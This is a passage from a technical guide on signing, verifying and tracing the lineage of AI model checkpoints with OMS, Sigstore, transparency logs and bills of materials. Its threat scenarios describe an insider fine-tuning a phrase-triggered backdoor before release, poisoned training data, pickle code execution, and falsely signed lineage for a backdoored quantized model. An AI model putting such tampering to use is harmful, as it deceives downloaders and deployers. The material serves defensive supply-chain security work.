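Every byte has to pass through the hash function, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the checkpoint. One processor core computes SHA-256 at very roughly 0.5 GB per second, or several times faster if it has special instructions for the job. Taking 0.5 GB per second:

| Method | 16 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 32 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 16 cores, hashing 1 GB shards in parallel | 2 seconds | 2 minutes |
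| Time just to read the files from a drive at 5 GB per second | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |

With 16 cores, the drive becomes the bottleneck, so more cores would not help. Sharding lets many cores hash a large file at once, which they otherwise could not do because each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before. Without shards, the four weights files in the example could use only four cores, and hashing them would take 8 seconds. For comparison, downloading 16 GB over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two minutes.

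*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured hashing times for several models. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO 5995WX processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. That is about 0.33 GB per second at the slowest, a little below the rate assumed above. Saving the same model to a file took 34 seconds.

The Sentry system hashes the weights on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once, and then hashes the digests in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, this was up to 269 times as fast as on the AMD processor.

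The figure of 269 is for the hash function SHA3. For SHA-256, the OMS default, the gain on the same RTX A6000 was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times, because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for SHA-256. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, it reached 52 times. The baseline was also a sequential program, which presumably left most of the 64 cores idle. Thirty cores hashing shards in parallel might have matched the RTX A6000 on SHA-256, if the computer could supply the data fast enough.

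Sentry also can't simply replace the hashing step in OMS. Its Merkle tree over blocks of weights gives a different digest from an ordinary SHA-256 of the file, so the publisher and the downloader would both have to use the Merkle tree. Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory, but the tokenizer and configuration files aren't loaded there, so they need a separate check.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), of Intel Labs, make a similar proposal in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They say that checking 100 GB takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU. They give no test machine or baseline, so these figures are best read as estimates, and they don't agree very well with each other. If 100 GB takes five minutes, the speed is 0.33 GB per second, but their estimate of 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each implies 1.4 to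 2.8 GB per second.

The paper's claim that a GPU can check each gigabyte in under a millisecond could only hold for data already in GPU memory. The paper gives the speed of the connection between the computer's main memory and the GPU as 32 GB per second, so a gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds just to arrive.

Spoczynski and Melara's better argument for GPU hashing is security. If the main processor checks a checkpoint and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine can alter the weights after the check and before the model runs. Hashing the weights once they are on the GPU removes most of that opportunity.

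Hashing time should not deter a publisher, which hashes each release once. Half an hour for a terabyte is very little after weeks of training. Hashing is a greater burden for a company that loads the same model onto hundreds of machines several times a day and wants to check it every time.

### When to sign

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing the model during training and checking the signature at every later use: when somebody uploads the model to a hub, puts it into an application or builds another model on it. Signing during training means that the signature already exists at release, when outsiders start to need it.

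Suppose training ends on 1 March and the laboratory releases the model on 22 March. In between, people test the model and copy it from one storage system to another. An employee with write access fine-tunes a backdoor into the weights and replaces the files. The testers miss the backdoor because it responds only to a particular phrase. On 22 March the release software hashes whatever is in the folder and signs it with the laboratory's genuine key, so every downloader sees a valid signature on weights that the training run never produced.

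If the training software had signed the checkpoint on 1 March, the release software could have checked that signature first and stopped when the altered files failed the check. It should also check that the root digest matches the one the laboratory intends to release. Otherwise the employee could substitute an earlier checkpoint from the same run, saved before safety training, which might also have a genuine signature.

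This is straightforward only if nothing is supposed to change between training and release. A laboratory may convert the weights to another format, quantize them or train them a little more, and the digests will then differ for legitimate reasons. An insider could hide a change in one of those steps, so each step needs its own signed record. For files that no step should have changed, the laboratory can simply compare the two manifests.

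There is also a reason to sign after review, since a signature made at the end of training can't show that the model passed a review that hadn't happened yet. For agent skills, NVIDIA recommends scanning the folder for problems, dealing with any that are found, and then signing exactly the folder that will be published. A laboratory that signs both after training and after review has a record of what training produced and what it approved, and the second signature takes very little extra work.

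Even with two signatures, an insider who controls the release software may be able to sign anything. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an arrangement that records each signature in a transparency log. The company can then detect unexpected signatures in its name, but only if someone there monitors the log.

An insider who acts during training is harder to deal with. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models. If sabotage happens before training ends, both signatures will cover the sabotaged weights.

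### Is a plain hash enough?

Instead of signing a checkpoint, a laboratory could post the SHA-256 digest of each file on its website, and anyone could compare it with the digest of their own copy. This works well for a single release and a careful reader. If the reader gets the digest from the laboratory's own site over a secure connection, a match proves as much about the bytes as a signature would.

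But an intruder could replace a digest stored on the hub along with the file, so the laboratory has to publish the digest for every new release somewhere else that readers can trust. A laboratory with 200 checkpoints would have to publish 200 root digests on a site that it keeps secure and online for years. With signatures, the reader needs to get only one public key from a trusted source, and can use it to check all 200 checkpoints and any future ones. The signature file can come from anywhere, including a stranger's re-upload, because nobody can alter it without detection.

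NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares checksums when it downloads files. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as "separate from and complementary to" this comparison. A checksum is enough to catch an interrupted download, while a valid signature shows that NVIDIA signed the files.

Software publishers solved most of this problem long ago. Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, comes with a text file of SHA-256 digests and a separate signature over that file. OMS works the same way but adds shards for very large files, support for nested folders and a standard place for further claims. A laboratory that already publishes digests has done the slow part, and signing the list adds almost no computing time.

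### What a valid signature leaves open

If `example-8b` verifies, the downloader has the files that the key holder signed. The model's quality is still unknown, because OMS does not require a publisher to run any tests before signing.

Signing a model's files also does not cover the origin of its training data, as Sharif notes in a 2026 proposal for a wider signing standard. If somebody planted poisoned documents in the data and the model learned a backdoor from them, the laboratory will sign the backdoor along with the rest of the model, and the signature will protect both from tampering.

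A valid signature also doesn't rule out harmful code. Google (2025) warns that attackers can exploit some formats for saving models to run their own code. The best known is pickle, a general format for saving Python objects, which can execute commands as soon as somebody opens the file. If malicious code is in the file before signing, the signature will verify and the code will still run. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that a company might apply in addition to checking signatures.

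A signature also stays valid after someone discovers a problem with the checkpoint, so if the laboratory finds a backdoor in `example-8b` a year after release, it will have to warn its users some other way. The warning can include the root digest so anyone with a copy can check whether it is the affected one, whatever name they downloaded it under.

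## Tie a signature to its publisher and verify a download

A valid signature proves only that whoever made it had the private key. The downloader also needs evidence that the key belongs to the publisher, such as IBM, and has to get that evidence from a source that an impostor does not control.

OMS supports several ways of tying a signature to its publisher. OpenSSF (2025) lists bare keys, self-signed certificates, certificates from a company's own authority and "keyless" signing through Sigstore. A model hub can also sign on behalf of the people who upload to it.

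### A bare public key

The simplest arrangement is a public key in a text file. For one of its Granite model images, Red Hat tells administrators to download its signing key from the customer portal and use it to verify the image, which comes from a separate registry. Administrators therefore have to trust the portal to supply the right key. An intruder who replaced the image would also have to replace the key on the portal, and anyone who had saved the original key could still detect the change.

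The main danger is theft of the private key. As long as people accept the key, the thief can sign anything with it, and the signatures look the same as the publisher's own. With a bare key, the publisher gets no warning and may find out only when somebody comes across a forged model. Red Hat's procedure also uses a signature log, which helps reveal misuse. To recover, the publisher has to create a new key, sign every release again and reach everyone who saved the old key.

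The model-signing library can use a key held in a hardware device, according to Sigstore. If the device never releases the key, a thief can't copy it, but an intruder with access to the device may still be able to sign with it.

Bare keys suit organisations that already deal with each other. A hospital with one model supplier, for example, can get the key from a person it knows. Bare keys are less practical for a public release with thousands of unknown downloaders, because the publisher cannot contact them all if the key changes.

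### A company certificate

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. A certificate authority, which may be a commercial firm or a department of the publisher, issues it. The downloader installs the authority's own certificate once, as the root of trust. The publisher can then give each team its own signing key and replace those keys without asking downloaders to do anything.

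This scheme can fail if somebody steals a signing key. It can also fail if the authority issues a certificate to the wrong person by mistake, or if somebody steals the authority's key and issues certificates to themselves. As with a bare key, nobody is alerted when this happens. Recovery is easier because the authority can revoke a certificate, but revocation protects only downloaders whose software checks for it.

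Certificates also expire, which is a problem for models that people use for years. If a laboratory signs a checkpoint in 2026 with a certificate that expires in 2027, a downloader in 2028 needs a trustworthy timestamp to know that the signature predates the expiry. The date on the signer's own computer is not enough, since someone who stole the signing key could set it to anything.

With a self-signed certificate, the publisher vouches for its own key, so the certificate gives no more evidence of who the publisher is than a bare key would. Red Hat warns that many companies' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

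### Keyless signing through Sigstore

Sigstore does away with the long-lived private key. "Keyless" is a slightly misleading name, because the signer still uses a key, but only for one signature. Suppose an engineer at the laboratory signs `example-8b` this way at 14:03:

1. The tool creates a new key pair and opens a login page. The engineer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and that provider returns a token, a short signed note of who logged in.
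2. The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to the engineer's email address for ten minutes, and records the certificate in a public log.
3. The tool signs the manifest and sends the signature to Rekor, another public log, which returns a signed timestamp.
4. The tool discards the private key.

A year later the certificate has expired, but a downloader's software can use the timestamp to confirm that the signature was made within those ten minutes. If a thief had recovered the key and used it at 15:00, the signature would have failed verification.

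A training pipeline can log in with its own identity, so the certificate names an automated workflow instead of an employee who might leave.

The downloader needs to know the expected identity and which login provider confirms it. For the Granite models, IBM gives the identity `granite.preview@ibm.com` and a login service it runs itself.

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees only that somebody logged in under that identity at that time. That person may have stolen the account, and even its rightful owner may have signed the wrong file.

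### How a transparency log exposes theft

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record that lets its operator add entries but lets nobody remove one unnoticed. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, as the Sentry system does with blocks of weights, so that one digest at the top covers them all. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the digests needed to recompute the path from that entry to the top. If the log has a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 digests, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte and fit easily in the signature file.

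Anyone who saved the top digest yesterday can check that today's log still contains everything it held then. If the operator showed different logs to different people, those people could find out by comparing their top digests.

None of this stops a thief from signing. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that an entry in the log does not show that the content is trustworthy, and that most of the benefit comes from somebody watching for entries that should not be there. Suppose a thief gets into the engineer's account on Friday evening and signs a backdoored copy of `example-8b`. Every downloader's check will pass, and the laboratory may never find out unless it searches the log for its own identity. The thief can't delete the log entry, so a laboratory that searches every hour will find it the same evening.

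The free tool for this is rekor-monitor. Trail of Bits spent part of 2025 getting it ready for production use, and anyone with a GitHub repository can run it. A hosted service that would email people about new entries was still a proposal in December 2025. A laboratory that signs forty checkpoints a day also needs to compare the log automatically with its list of releases, because people will soon stop reading that many alerts.

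An attacker could also target Sigstore's own systems. The table follows the analysis in the *Threat Model* and adds the recovery step for a login provider.

| What the attacker controls | What they can do | How people could notice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signing account | Sign anything that downloaders accept from that account | The publisher finds unexpected log entries | The login provider restores the account |
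| A login provider | Sign as any of the provider's users | Publishers find unexpected log entries | Downloaders stop accepting that provider |
| Fulcio | Sign as anyone | Publishers find certificates that they never requested | Sigstore's root key holders revoke Fulcio's key |
| Rekor | Backdate signatures, or deny that genuine ones exist | Monitors find missing or conflicting entries | Root key holders replace Rekor's key, and publishers may have to sign again |
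| The root keys | Impersonate all of Sigstore's services | Monitors may notice | None, unless Sigstore regains control of the root |

The root keys are the hardest to attack because their holders belong to different organisations and keep them offline, and changes need signatures from several holders, such as three out of five. A stolen account is far more likely than a stolen root key, so Sigstore recommends two-factor login for every account used to sign.

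Restoring the account does not remove the thief's signature from the log or stop it from verifying. The abstract of a KubeCon (2025) talk notes that most people would rather not switch to a new identity. The laboratory therefore has to tell downloaders which digests to reject, or to ignore signatures made during certain hours. The log gives it a full list of what the thief signed, which Sigstore's *Don’t Panic* describes as a large help to investigators. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes requiring several identity checks for each signature, so that one stolen login would not be enough to sign. It has a working prototype built on Sigstore.

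Sigstore recommends keyless signing as the default for models. That seems right for public releases, mainly because a publisher has some chance of discovering a theft, but it makes signing depend on the login provider and on Sigstore. A company can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but if outsiders can't read its log, they have to trust the company to watch it.

### When the hub is involved: NVIDIA and Kaggle

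The NGC Catalog and Kaggle have both added OMS signatures, but the signatures prove different things.

NVIDIA signs its own models with a company key just before publishing them in the NGC Catalog. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a "Signed" badge on the model's page and a command that lists which models have a signed version. To verify a model, the downloader fetches the files, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the open-source tool.

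That certificate comes from NGC's own servers, so a first-time user who fetches it along with the model has to trust NGC at that moment. An intruder who controlled those servers could supply a false model with a matching signature and certificate. A user who had saved the real certificate months earlier would notice the switch, so it makes sense to fetch the certificate once and keep it.

NVIDIA's announcement uses a model page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, as its example. The signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not whether they match what Meta released. For that, the downloader has to take NVIDIA's word or look for evidence from Meta.

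OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Kaggle prototype that signs models for anyone who uploads them. The author uploads files in the usual way, and Kaggle, acting as the login provider, confirms the author's account to Sigstore. Kaggle then obtains a short-lived certificate in the account's name, signs the model, stores the signature next to it and displays the result. Access controls limit who can sign for an organisation. Every signature goes into the public log, and downloaders can repeat the check on their own machines.

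This design's great strength is that the publisher does nothing extra, but the root of trust now includes the hub. Someone who steals the publisher's password can get valid signatures in the publisher's name, and an intruder inside the hub might get them in any account's name. A publisher who watches the log could detect either, and the hub could then lock the account or cancel the intruder's access. However, the hub signs whatever arrives, so its signature can't reveal a change made before upload.

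To verify that a signed model came from Meta, the downloader still has to know which account is Meta's, because a spoofed account can also produce a valid signature in its own name. OpenSSF's promise of "no more guessing whether a model came from 'Meta' or a spoofed account" is therefore too optimistic.

NVIDIA's approach works well for a single publisher that many people already know, but a hub with a million uploaders could hardly ask each of them to run a certificate authority. The hub can cover all of them by signing models at upload, though a downloader learns little from the signature if they know nothing about the account. A large publisher could reasonably sign with its own identity before upload and let the hub add a second signature.

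### What Hugging Face supports

As of late 2026, Hugging Face does not appear to check OMS signatures or display their status, but publishers can still upload them. IBM released the Granite 4.0 series in October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). It has signed all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it has on the site and has continued to sign later versions.

In June 2026, the file list for IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* showed the signature, `model.sig`, as an 11 kB file in a 17.6 GB repository, with nothing to mark it as special. The weights had changed about two months earlier, and the model card and signature had both changed a month after that. IBM probably edited the card and had to sign again, because its signature covers the card.

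The same page shows "verified" next to the latest commit (a saved change to the repository), but this label concerns a different kind of signature. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, anyone can make a commit under someone else's name because git does not check who the author is. To prove authorship, a user can sign the commit with GPG, an older signing program, and upload the public key to their Hugging Face account. The site labels a signed commit "Verified" if the signature matches and "Unverified" if it doesn't. Unsigned commits get no label.

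Outsiders can't easily repeat this check because Hugging Face does not publish users' public keys and has no date for doing so, according to a reply in *Location of Public GPG Keys*. The downloader therefore depends on the website's label, which an intruder who controls the website could also change.

The label may also appear on commits that the uploader did not sign. One commit on the page of Cortex's *llama-nemotron* has the label even though the uploader made it with Hugging Face's own software library. Hugging Face may well have signed that commit automatically with its own key, although its guide describes only signatures made by users. If so, the label shows that the change came through a logged-in account, and nothing more about who wrote it.

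Organisations can have a "verified" badge too, which appears to depend on showing control of an email address at the organisation's domain. Checking for the badge would have helped visitors spot the fake OpenAI repository in May 2026. But a missing badge is weak evidence of a fake. In the undated *Request Organization Verification for "Qwen" (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*, myazid asks Hugging Face to give one to Alibaba's Qwen account, the genuine home of one of the most widely used model families. The badge also applies to the account, not the files, so it would remain if somebody broke into the account.

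Hugging Face has put more work into protecting uploads. Since June 2026, publishers have been able to upload from an automated pipeline without storing a password-like token there. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* explains that the pipeline proves its identity with a token from its own provider and gets permission to write to one repository for one hour. A stolen personal token works until somebody revokes it. The company has also added passkey login, which lets users sign in with a fingerprint or security key instead of a password.

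These measures make it harder to upload a false model under someone else's name, but they don't give the downloader anything to verify. They could still become the basis for signatures. PyPI, the main site for Python packages, already ties signed statements to the same kind of pipeline identity. It also warns publishers that a weakness in the pipeline can be as bad as a stolen password.

### How often people sign, and how well

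Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signatures on three software sites and Hugging Face. They included only projects with at least five versions (or five commits, on Hugging Face). These are their figures for 2023:

| Site | What people sign | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
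| Docker Hub | Software images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and 296 had a valid signature, or about one in every 6,800 commits. The researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed because Hugging Face declined to give them the public keys.

Maven Central was the only site that required signatures, but more than a quarter of its signatures failed, nearly always because of a problem with the key. For example, some keys had expired, in some cases before the publisher signed with them, and the researchers could not find others. Docker Hub's perfect score is less impressive because its signing tool did not let people upload bad signatures and the researchers could see only whether a signature existed.

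Widely publicised attacks, including the 2020 SolarWinds hack, had no visible effect on how many people signed. Having signed before mattered much more, since projects outside Maven Central that had already signed something were about 40 times as likely as the average to sign their next version.

These numbers predate OMS, and they can't be compared with today's "verified" labels if Hugging Face has since started signing commits itself.

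Automatic signing can greatly distort such counts. In *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026) examined 16 million commits by 71,694 active users. They found that 89% of users had at least one signed commit, but that figure includes the commits GitHub signs automatically, as it does for most changes made in the browser. Excluding those, only 5.94% of users had ever signed a commit.

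About one in eight of the signatures that people made themselves failed GitHub's check. In nearly three-quarters of those cases, no GitHub account had the matching public key on file, most likely because the user had never uploaded it. Of the people who had signed commits on their own machines, 42% later stopped signing but kept making commits. Users had left 99.8% of expired keys unrevoked. An expired key is much less useful to a thief than a current one, but the figure suggests that few developers think about their keys after creating them.

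An AI company with a release team should do better than software developers, but most of the recorded failures come from people having to look after keys for years. Keyless signing replaces that job with watching the log, and neither study shows whether people will do that any more reliably.

### Checking a download

The steps below use IBM's Granite 4.1 model on Hugging Face as the example.

1. **Fix the exact revision.** Each commit has a 40-character identifier, which the site shortens to its first seven characters (`1504002` for the version described above). Download that commit by its full identifier. The default, `main`, means whatever is newest.
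2. **Get the expected identity from outside the hub.** IBM publishes the identity and login provider on its own website. The model card is the wrong place to look, since an impostor can write one. Copy the identity exactly, because IBM's page spells it in lower case in the text and with capitals in the command.
3. **Verify the signature, recompute the digests and compare them.** One command does all three:

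```
model_signing verify sigstore . \
  --signature model.sig \
  --ignore-paths .git \
  --ignore-paths .gitattributes \
  --identity "$IDENTITY" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

4. **Load the model only if the command succeeds**, and load it from the folder that the command checked.

If a model is signed with a certificate or a bare key, step 2 is to get that certificate or key instead, and the command is different. The verification tool needs checking too, since a tampered copy could approve anything. NVIDIA suggests comparing the tool's digest with a known value when installing it.

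A check can fail for reasons other than an attack. Git can download small placeholder files instead of the weights, and their digests will not match, so IBM tells users to fetch the large files first. Saving a note in the folder can also make the check fail. IBM describes its signing as experimental and warns of changes that might break it. After a failure, it is safest to delete the folder, download it again, and not use the model until the check passes.

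### How a check can pass and still not protect

The most common problem is that nobody verifies the download. The usual software for loading models accepts an unsigned checkpoint without a warning, even if somebody has deleted the signature. A company can guard against this by keeping a list of publishers that sign their checkpoints. If IBM is on the list and a Granite 4.1 download has no `model.sig`, the software should refuse to load it.

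A signature can also be genuine but come from the wrong party. Anyone with a Google account can sign a copy of Granite through Sigstore, and the signature will be valid for that person's email address. The model-signing tool therefore requires an expected identity, but this requirement is useless if the downloader copies that identity from the signature file. The identity provider also matters, because a careless login service might let a stranger register someone else's email address.

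If a downloader tells the tool to ignore all unsigned files to avoid false alarms, the tool won't flag extra files. IBM's command is safer because it skips only two named items, both belonging to git.

An old version passed off as a new one is harder to catch. Suppose the laboratory corrects a serious flaw in `example-8b` and releases a second version, and somebody uploads the first version's files under the new name. The check passes because the laboratory signed those files. The log's timestamp may reveal the swap, for example if the signature is from March and the new version came out in September. Comparing the root digest with the one the laboratory lists for the current release is more reliable. A company that pinned the revision in March will also keep using the flawed version until someone decides to update.

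The files that load can also differ from the files that were checked, even without an attacker. Hugging Face's page for Granite 4.1 suggests loading the model with code that contains its name, `ibm-granite/granite-4.1-8b`. Someone who verifies a folder and then runs that code will load a separate, unverified copy, either one the software stored earlier or a new download. Giving the path of the verified folder instead of the name avoids this. On a shared machine, the folder should also be read-only from before the check until the model has loaded, so that nobody can change the files in between.

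## Keep the record intact through fine-tuning, conversion and re-upload

The laboratory's signature on `example-8b` covers seven particular files, and many of the people who run the model will never load any of them. The full checkpoint takes up 16 GB, which is too much for most laptops, so they download a copy that somebody else has quantized to 4 bits per weight:

8,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 4 GB

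Real files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors. People who quantize models often publish them as GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and settings into one file for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. That file has a single digest, which matches none of the seven in the laboratory's manifest. A check against the laboratory's signature would therefore fail whether the file was an honest conversion or someone had tampered with the weights.

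Other changes affect the signature differently:

| What someone does with `example-8b` | Digests of the weights files | What the laboratory's signature still proves |
|---|---|---|
| Re-uploads an exact copy | Unchanged | The same as before |
| Publishes an adapter for it | Unchanged, since the adapter is a separate file | That the base is genuine, but nothing about the adapter |
| Repacks the same weights into eight files or another format | New | Nothing about the weights |
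| Fine-tunes, merges or quantizes it | New | Nothing about the weights |

Fine-tuning often leaves `tokenizer.json` unchanged, so one of the seven digests may still match. That match is no evidence that one model descends from the other, because anyone can copy a tokenizer into a folder of unrelated weights. Model cards survive changes to the weights, but *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that whoever redistributes the checkpoint can falsify the card.

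Adapters are the easiest derived models to handle. The downloader can verify the base model with the laboratory's signature and needs new evidence only for the small added file, including which base it belongs to. C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for signed records of how people made a media file, notes in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that an adapter has no practical use with a model of a different architecture. But an adapter trained on a fine-tune of `example-8b` would also load on the original, so loading doesn't show which model it came from.

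### A signed statement for each step

The remedy is for everyone who changes a model to sign a statement about the change. CoSAI treats anyone who makes a derived model as a producer, with the same duty to sign as the original publisher. Before changing the model, the producer verifies the parent's signature and computes the parent's digest. Afterwards, the producer computes the output's digest and signs a statement containing both digests and the operation.

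The parent's digest should come from the files that the training or conversion software loads. A producer who copies it from a web page can record the wrong digest without knowing it, because the software may have fetched a newer version under the same name.

Google describes a typical AI application as the work of several teams, with one training a large model and another fine-tuning it for a task. Suppose a medical software company fine-tunes `example-8b` on clinical notes and publishes `example-8b-clinic`. A volunteer then quantizes that to 4 bits. There are three signed statements, again with invented digests:

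| Signer | Parent's digest | Operation | Output's digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | none | training from random weights | c41e70... |
| Company | c41e70... | fine-tuning | 7d2b19... |
| Volunteer | 7d2b19... | quantization to 4 bits | e093fa... |

The volunteer's could look like this in the in-toto format that OMS also uses, though the predicate type here is made up:

```
{
  "subject": [
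    { "name": "example-8b-clinic-Q4", "digest": { "sha256": "e093fa..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "example/derived-model/v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "parent": { "name": "example-8b-clinic", "digest": "7d2b19..." },
    "operation": "quantization to 4 bits"
  }
}
```

A downloader with the 4 GB file can follow the chain backwards. They hash the file, get e093fa, find the volunteer's statement and check its signature. That statement lists 7d2b19 as the parent, so they look for the statement with that digest as its output, which is the company's. The company's statement leads to c41e70 and the laboratory. Besides their own file, the downloader needs only three small documents, not the two 16 GB checkpoints.

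The downloader has to decide whether to believe three signers instead of one. If the volunteer who signed last is a stranger, the laboratory's excellent reputation is no reason to believe the volunteer's statement. A merge adds more signers, because its statement has to list every parent model and the downloader has to trace each parent's history.

### When the middle statement is missing

Now remove the company's statement. Perhaps the company never signed one, or somebody lost it when copying the files.

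The downloader still knows that the volunteer released this exact file and named 7d2b19 as its parent, and that the laboratory released c41e70. But nothing connects 7d2b19 to c41e70, so they have no evidence that the laboratory's model is in the lineage. If the laboratory announces a backdoor in `example-8b`, the downloader can't tell from the signed records whether their file is affected. The volunteer's model card may mention `example-8b`, but that would only be an uploader declaration.

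The gap is at least easy to repair. The volunteer's statement identifies the missing parent exactly, so anyone who finds a copy of the fine-tuned checkpoint can hash it to check that it is the right one. The company can also sign its statement a year late, and nobody else has to sign again. Neither would be possible if the volunteer had recorded only the name `example-8b-clinic` and the company had since deleted or replaced the files.

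The volunteer could prevent the problem by publishing copies of all the earlier statements along with the model, since the statements are tiny and a copy is as good as the original. A weaker option is for the volunteer to list the model's full ancestry in their own statement. If the company's statement then disappears, the downloader still has the volunteer's signed claim that it existed, which is secondhand evidence but better than none.

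Someone could also delete a statement to hide a parent with an awkward licence. The model's signature would still verify, because it doesn't cover the other statements. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean therefore wants consumers to list the statements they require and who must have signed them. A consumer without such a list won't notice the deletion.

CoSAI tells companies that record lineage to plan for gaps, because some suppliers may sign only the files and keep no detailed record of where a model came from. It recommends keeping whatever partial verification is possible. That seems sensible as long as the software reports where the chain stops. A green tick for "two of three links verified" would mislead people, especially if the unverified link is the one to the base model.

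### Formats that can carry the link

At least four existing formats could hold the parent's digest.

An OMS signature has no field for a parent model, even though CoSAI calls its second maturity level "signature chaining". ralphbean opposes adding anything to the OMS statement that another document could hold. Those other documents can cite the root digest that OMS provides. The library's README, *model transparency*, describes a `digest` command that computes this digest without signing anything, so a fine-tuner can identify a parent model even if its publisher never signed it.

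SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of guidelines for proving how software was built. A SLSA provenance record lists the inputs to a build and the platform that ran it. If fine-tuning counts as a build, the base model is one of the inputs. SLSA advises trusting a small number of well-protected platforms and letting them sign the records. This suits lineage well, because a company that fine-tunes on a shared platform can't easily claim a false parent if the platform records which files it loaded. But SLSA doesn't cover producers who set out to deceive, and a model's SLSA level doesn't depend on the level of its inputs, so a carefully recorded fine-tune can have a parent of unknown origin.

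A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both record one model as the ancestor of another. C2PA warns that an attacker can edit an unsigned SPDX file, including its checksums, so the publisher has to sign the list separately. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) used existing tools to demonstrate a server cluster that checks a model's bill of materials before deployment. The cluster rejected a signed model because of its licence.

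C2PA manifests are signed from the start and list a product's "ingredients". For a fine-tuned model, these are the base model and the fine-tuning data. C2PA also suggests recording each checkpoint saved during training, with the previous checkpoint as an ingredient, so that users can trace two releases from the same training run back to where they diverged. The guidance has no section on quantization and leaves open how to describe several models working together. CoSAI thinks C2PA does more than a plain model signature needs.

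| Format | Where the parent goes | Usable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Nowhere, but other documents can cite its root digest | Yes, for each checkpoint on its own |
| SLSA provenance | The list of build inputs | Yes, where both sides agree on how to describe a model build |
| SPDX or CycloneDX | An ancestor entry | Yes, if the producer also signs the list |
| C2PA manifest | An ingredient | For fine-tunes and adapters; quantization needs a private convention |

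People who work on these formats disagree about whether the parent belongs in the SLSA record, the bill of materials or both. For now, the most practical combination is probably an OMS signature for the files and a signed bill of materials for the parent, plus a SLSA record if a shared platform did the fine-tuning or conversion. Two companies that agree on the details can already exchange such records and check them automatically. Someone browsing a model hub can't expect to find these records and would have to trace the model's history by hand.

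### A signed false statement is still false

Suppose the volunteer quantized a different model, one with a backdoor, instead of `example-8b-clinic`, then signed a statement that 7d2b19 was the parent. Every signature in the chain would be valid and every digest would match, but the stated lineage would be false.

The parent's digest adds no protection here, because anyone can copy it from the company's public signature file without downloading the model. Liu and Tsai (2026) similarly point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that anyone can sign a backdoored quantized file as validly as a faithful one, and that the original publisher's signature isn't linked to either.

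Publishers can also have ordinary business reasons to lie about the base model. For example, a company that built its product on a model with a non-commercial licence might instead name a parent with a permissive licence.

Signing does make a false claim more specific. "Based on example-8b" is vague enough to cover almost anything, but "I quantized the checkpoint with digest 7d2b19 and got the file with digest e093fa" is either true or false. An outsider might be able to test it by quantizing the same checkpoint and checking whether the same file comes out.

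### Checking a conversion by repeating it

If the outsider gets an identical file, they know it is a faithful quantization of the company's model without having to trust the volunteer, even if nobody signed it. Software developers already do this with "reproducible builds". More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out byte for byte the same when somebody rebuilds them.

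In August 2026, Liu and Tsai checked whether the quantization in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face could be repeated. Two had no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. Repeating it should otherwise be easy, since llama.cpp quantizes models on an ordinary processor without training.

That zero reflects a strict test. Liu and Tsai required the settings used to compile the conversion software, and GGUF has no field for them, so a repository could pass only if its model card listed them. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148 of the 198 repositories if the declared base model's weights count as the source, and for 111 if the repository itself must offer a full-precision version.

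They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by bartowski, a prolific uploader whose model cards disclose more than most. Using only what the cards said, they reproduced one of the eight. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven on a computer with an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers. To get identical bytes, two people have to fix all of the following:

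| What both runs must share | What Liu and Tsai found |
|---|---|
| The source weights | Quantizers usually start from their own 16-bit GGUF copy. In the one case tested, converting the original checkpoint again gave exactly the same copy. |
| The precision of each tensor | The label "Q4_K_M" names a preset, but bartowski kept some tensors at higher precision. For one model, the label alone reproduced none of 23 published versions, and the full recipe reproduced all 23. |
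| The calibration file | This file, called an imatrix, records which weights matter most when the model reads sample text. Recomputing it from the same text gave slightly different numbers in all 186 entries. |
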